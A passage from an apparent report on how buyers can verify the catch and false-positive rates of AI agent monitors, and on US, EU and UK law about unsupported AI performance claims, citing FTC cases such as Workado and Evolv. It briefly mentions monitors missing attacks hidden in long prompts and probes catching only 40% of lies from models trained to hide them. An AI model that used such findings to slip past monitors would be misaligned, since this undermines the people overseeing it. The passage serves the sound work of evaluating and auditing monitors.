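A customer who counts only known attacks can badly overestimate a monitor's catch rate. Suppose a company learns of 40 attacks, and the monitor flagged 38 of them, for an apparent catch rate of 95%. If there were another 20 attacks that neither the monitor nor anyone else detected, the true rate is 38 out of 60, or 63%. Those 20 are missing from the calculation, like the applicants in New York whose sex or race nobody recorded.

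The customer can plant attacks instead, but staged attacks may differ from real ones. The staged attacks also have to differ from one another. If a team invents 10 attacks and makes about 28 versions of each, and the monitor tends to catch either all versions of an attack or none, the test is about as precise as one with 10 cases.

A smaller trial can still expose a bad monitor. Suppose a customer plants 30 distinct attacks. A monitor with a true catch rate of 93% would miss seven or more of them less than 1% of the time, so seven misses would be strong evidence against the claimed rate. But 28 catches out of 30 would be consistent with a true rate from about 78% to 99%.

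The false-positive rate is much easier to check, and customers have no good reason to skip it. About 2,000 harmless sessions are enough to confirm a rate of 5.5% to within one percentage point. Nearly all of a typical customer's sessions are harmless, so the customer can run the monitor on 2,000 ordinary sessions and count the flags without labelling any data. If the monitor flags 15% of them, its false-positive rate is well above 5.5%.

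Customers could also share the work of measuring the catch rate. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidance for banks mentions pooled audits, in which several institutions examine a supplier together. The test cases could be kept secret, as some already are for chatbots. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a chatbot safety test with 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 kept private for the official test. A similar private collection of agent sessions would allow customers to test every vendor's product on the same 278 attacks, or many more, without the vendors having trained on them.

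### What to ask for, and why vendors hold back

Until a shared test exists, a buyer can ask the vendor for:

- the number of bad cases in its test and the number caught, with the same two counts for harmless cases, since "93%" could mean 28 out of 30 or 930 out of 1,000;
- where the cases came from, who labelled them, how many distinct attacks they included, and whether the harmless ones resembled the buyer's own work;
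- the threshold, and whether the vendor set it before seeing the test data;
- the results of a cheap text classifier and a language-model judge on the same sessions;
- the share of bad cases that reached a person after any second review;
- the exact version of the model tested, and a commitment to retest after changes to the model, its instructions or its tools;
- a trial in which the buyer plants its own attacks and may share the results with other customers.

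A vendor that has tested its product well should already have most of these answers, but it may be reluctant to give them, sometimes for good reason. AIUC-1 advises companies to limit what they publish about their systems, including performance metrics, to avoid helping attackers. Knowing that a particular live monitor misses nearly every attack in a very long prompt, as DeepMind's plain probe did in testing, would help an attacker much more than knowing the monitor's overall catch rate.

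The UK roadmap lists other reasons companies give auditors too little information. Some worry about trade secrets, some put delivering the product first, some don't realise what risks their systems pose, and some lack organised records to hand over. *Null Compliance* adds that employers have reason not to audit their hiring tools, because a bad result could help someone sue them. A vendor might avoid measuring its false-positive rate for a similar reason.

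A vendor can keep details from attackers without hiding them from customers. It could publish its overall counts and show serious buyers the breakdown by type of attack under a confidentiality agreement.

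## What happens legally when a safety claim cannot be backed up?

In the United States, a company must have adequate evidence for an objective claim about its product before it advertises the claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, has enforced this rule against sellers of an AI-text detector, weapons scanners and facial recognition software. Texas reached a similar settlement with a maker of medical AI. Some of these companies' claims had weaknesses that also appear in claims about probes and monitors, although none of the companies sells interpretability tools.

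### Evidence before the claim

In its policy statement on advertising substantiation, the FTC (1984) reasons that an objective claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it. Buyers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A company that makes such a claim without a reasonable basis therefore breaks the law, even if the claim later turns out to be true.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the harm a false claim could do, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would expect, among other things. An ad that says "tests prove" needs at least the tests it mentions. Health and safety claims generally need more support than others, according to Kelley Drye's *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, while exaggerations that nobody is likely to believe need none.

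A vendor that launches a monitor with a stated catch rate but doesn't test it until six months later breaks this rule in the meantime. The FTC says it often would not sue if the later evidence proved the claim true. The rule also requires less than a careful buyer would. The vendor must have the evidence but needn't publish it or let an outsider check it, so many unverified claims are legal.

### A student project sold as a 98% detector

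The Workado case is the closest parallel to an interpretability finding that becomes a product. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company advertised a detector that could tell AI-generated text from human writing with 98.3% accuracy. The model came from an undergraduate thesis by students in Norway, who had trained it on research abstracts and posted it online. They had measured the 98.3% on academic text. Workado never tested the detector on marketing copy and other plain text, which made up most of what its customers submitted.

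The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI writing was 74.5%, and the model identified only 53.2% of the AI writing. The FTC concluded that the detector would be "barely better than a coin toss" at predicting whether users' AI-written copy would be detected.

The comparison to a coin toss is too harsh, because a coin would also flag half of the human writing. If the 53.2% and 74.5% figures come from the same test, and that test was half human and half AI writing, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human writing, since (53.2 + 95.8)/2 = 74.5. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) calls the 53% "accuracy", although it is the share of AI writing the detector caught. Still, Workado had no basis for claiming 98%.

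The FTC voted 3-0 to approve the final order, which bars Workado from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence. The proposed order also required the company to post a description of that evidence online within a day of making a claim, a rule that would be useful for monitors. The terms the FTC listed didn't include a fine.

Workado could truthfully have advertised "98.3% on research abstracts, half of them written by ChatGPT". Likewise, Goodfire can report a 93% catch rate for its monitor on Kimi K3, but it would need more evidence to advertise the same rate for another model.

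### Missed knives and an "independent" test

Evolv sells walk-through weapons scanners and does about half of its business with schools. The FTC alleged that the company had claimed its scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife, and someone stabbed a student with it. School officials then made the scanners more sensitive, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%.

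A seller of such a scanner could quote the catch rate from a sensitive setting and the false-positive rate from a lenient one. Both figures would be true, but no customer could get both at the same setting.

Evolv had also advertised a report by a "fully independent third party". *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the FTC's allegations that Evolv helped design the experiment, worked with the testers to remove negative findings, and sponsored lunches at their conferences. Calling a test independent is a claim that needs support, so a monitor vendor that chose the test sessions should disclose that.

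Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), requires the company to have evidence from qualified people who used methods that their profession generally accepts as accurate. The evidence must also be sufficient "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". If a vendor of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were held to this standard, it couldn't rely on its own high interpretability scores and ignore the studies in which randomised models scored about as well.

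The order binds only Evolv, however. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards for evidence about AI performance are still developing.

The order gave some schools the right to cancel their contracts, but it excluded any school that had run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying, presumably because those schools had seen how the scanners performed. A customer should still try a monitor before buying it, but doing so may make it harder to argue later that the advertising was misleading.

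The schools that cancelled didn't get their earlier payments back. As Ferguson explains, the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that the FTC can't recover money for past violations under the part of the law it used against Evolv.

### Terms that the seller doesn't define

IntelliVision sold facial recognition software to manufacturers and other businesses, and advertised it as having "zero gender or racial bias". According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, tests by NIST, the US standards institute, found that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The company also claimed to have trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and generated variants of them.

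The claim about "bias" was harder to judge because people disagree about what the word means. In a separate statement on this case, Ferguson (2024) declined to choose a definition. He argued that because IntelliVision had used the word without defining it, the company had to be able to support every reasonable interpretation. One reasonable interpretation was equal error rates across groups, which the software didn't have.

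Pieces Technologies, which makes software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General found that the company's metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it stood by its rate.

If the claimed rate of severe hallucinations is per summary, a reviewer would have to check about 300,000 summaries without finding one to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that is more than 12 years of work for one person. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated over 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to test. Software could do most of the checking, but someone would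 then have to measure how many hallucinations the software missed.

The rate also depends on what counts as severe and whether the company counts errors per summary or per sentence. The 2024 settlement dealt with this sensibly. McDermott Will & Emery's *Texas AG's Landmark AI Settlement* reports that Pieces paid no penalty but must either explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculated it, or hire an independent auditor.

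### Enforcement in 2026

The FTC has continued to bring cases about AI marketing. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two suppliers to pay $930,000 in total (FTC, 2026). The FTC's *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* describes Active Listening, a service Cox sold to small businesses. Cox said that AI would pick out likely customers from conversations overheard by phones and televisions, and that the resulting ads would make people think "they must be a mind reader". In fact, Cox was reselling email lists, and the service used no voice data.

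This case concerned how a product worked, so it matters to companies that sell their products mainly on their method. A vendor that claimed to read a model's activations, but only read its text, could face a similar complaint even if its monitor worked well. The FTC also charged the suppliers with giving Cox deceptive sales material. A monitor vendor that writes a hosting company's sales pitch could therefore be liable for what that company tells customers.

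Advertising Law Updates' *The FTC's "Active Listening" Settlements* (2026) notes that many people had expected weaker enforcement after the FTC reversed its settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could draft fake reviews. That reversal is compatible with the "Active Listening" settlements because Rytr offered a tool that others might misuse, while Cox's suppliers wrote the deceptive claims themselves.

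An FTC proposal from July could affect tools that steer models. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the FTC warned companies they may be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" AI outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. If the FTC adopts the policy, a customer who buys a steering tool to comply with a state law could get into trouble because the tool changes the model's outputs as intended.

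These cases don't show whether any interpretability vendor has faced legal action over its claims. A vendor could also be under investigation without its customers knowing, because the FTC said in 1984 that it would rarely disclose such investigations before completing them.

### "Reads what the model is thinking"

The FTC can challenge an objective claim by arguing that the vendor had no reasonable basis for it, without proving the claim false. Suppose a vendor advertises a monitor that "reads what the model is thinking". The claim would be hard to prove false, because people disagree about whether models think, and nobody can look up a model's thoughts to check the monitor's answer. But a vendor that can't say how to test its claim will also struggle to show that it had a reasonable basis for making it.

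The vendor's best defence is that the phrase isn't an objective claim, because no sensible buyer takes "thinking" literally. Resect could defend calling NeuroWave a polygraph for neural networks in the same way. This defence is plausible for the phrase alone, but much less plausible if the vendor also promises on the same page to catch deceptive agents. On Ferguson's reasoning, the vendor would then need evidence for each reasonable interpretation.

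| What a buyer might take the claim to mean | Evidence the vendor would need |
|---|---|
| The monitor uses activations as well as text | Technical records of how it works |
| Activations reveal something that the text doesn't | A better result than a text classifier on the same new cases |
| The monitor's reports of what a model believes are true | Tests in which researchers know the belief from other evidence |
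| The monitor catches hidden misbehaviour | Catch and false-positive rates on sessions like the buyer's |

A vendor could easily have evidence for the first interpretation and almost none for the third. Researchers can test the third on models trained to hide something, but FAR.AI's largest probe caught a median of only 40% of such models' lies. A vendor with that result could advertise the 40% along with the false-positive rate and a description of the test, but couldn't use it to support a general claim to read a model's thoughts.

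This reasoning has limits. Ferguson was giving one commissioner's view, and the FTC promised in its 1984 statement to challenge only reasonable interpretations. The companies in the FTC cases settled, so no court decided whether the agency's complaints were right.

A regulator would probably find it easier to challenge a number or an absolute promise than a metaphor. The IntelliVision complaint challenged the unqualified claim that a photo or video couldn't fool the company's software. CTGT makes a similarly unqualified promise to "automatically detect and eliminate hallucinations", which its published test of 100 sensitive questions doesn't support. CTGT may have better evidence that it hasn't published.

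### Claims to investors

US securities law prohibits misleading investors about important facts, including in private funding rounds. The main anti-fraud rule requires proof that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, although the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can bring some cases for negligence. An honest but overoptimistic claim is therefore less risky in a pitch to investors than in an advertisement.

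In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay the SEC $400,000 in total over false claims about their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by saying AI completed customers' purchases, when human workers were completing them.

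These cases were mainly about AI that a company didn't have or didn't use as described. It would be harder to bring a case against a start-up that has a real probe but exaggerates its accuracy. But if the founders told investors that the probe had a 95% catch rate, knowing that the figure came from hand-picked sessions, they could face serious legal trouble.

### European rules

Most monitor vendors sell to businesses, and the EU and UK both prohibit misleading advertising to businesses. A 2006 EU directive lets courts or regulators demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or inadequate, which puts vendors in much the same position as the US rule does. The UK has similar regulations, and its advertising code requires companies to have documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them.

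Consumer law would also apply to a chatbot like Clarity if Guide Labs sold it to the public. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

The EU AI Act is more specific about performance, but mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, such as hiring tools. The makers of these systems must include accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

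Whether a monitor for AI agents is high-risk depends on how it is used. It could be high-risk if it served as a safety component in running an electricity grid, for example, though the Act's preamble excludes components used only for cybersecurity. A vendor that supplies a monitor for someone else's high-risk system must generally agree in writing on what information and technical access it will provide. The maker of a hiring tool could use that agreement to demand the monitor's error rates. It should ask for them explicitly, because the Act doesn't specify which accuracy metrics to report, and a vendor might otherwise supply only an AUROC.
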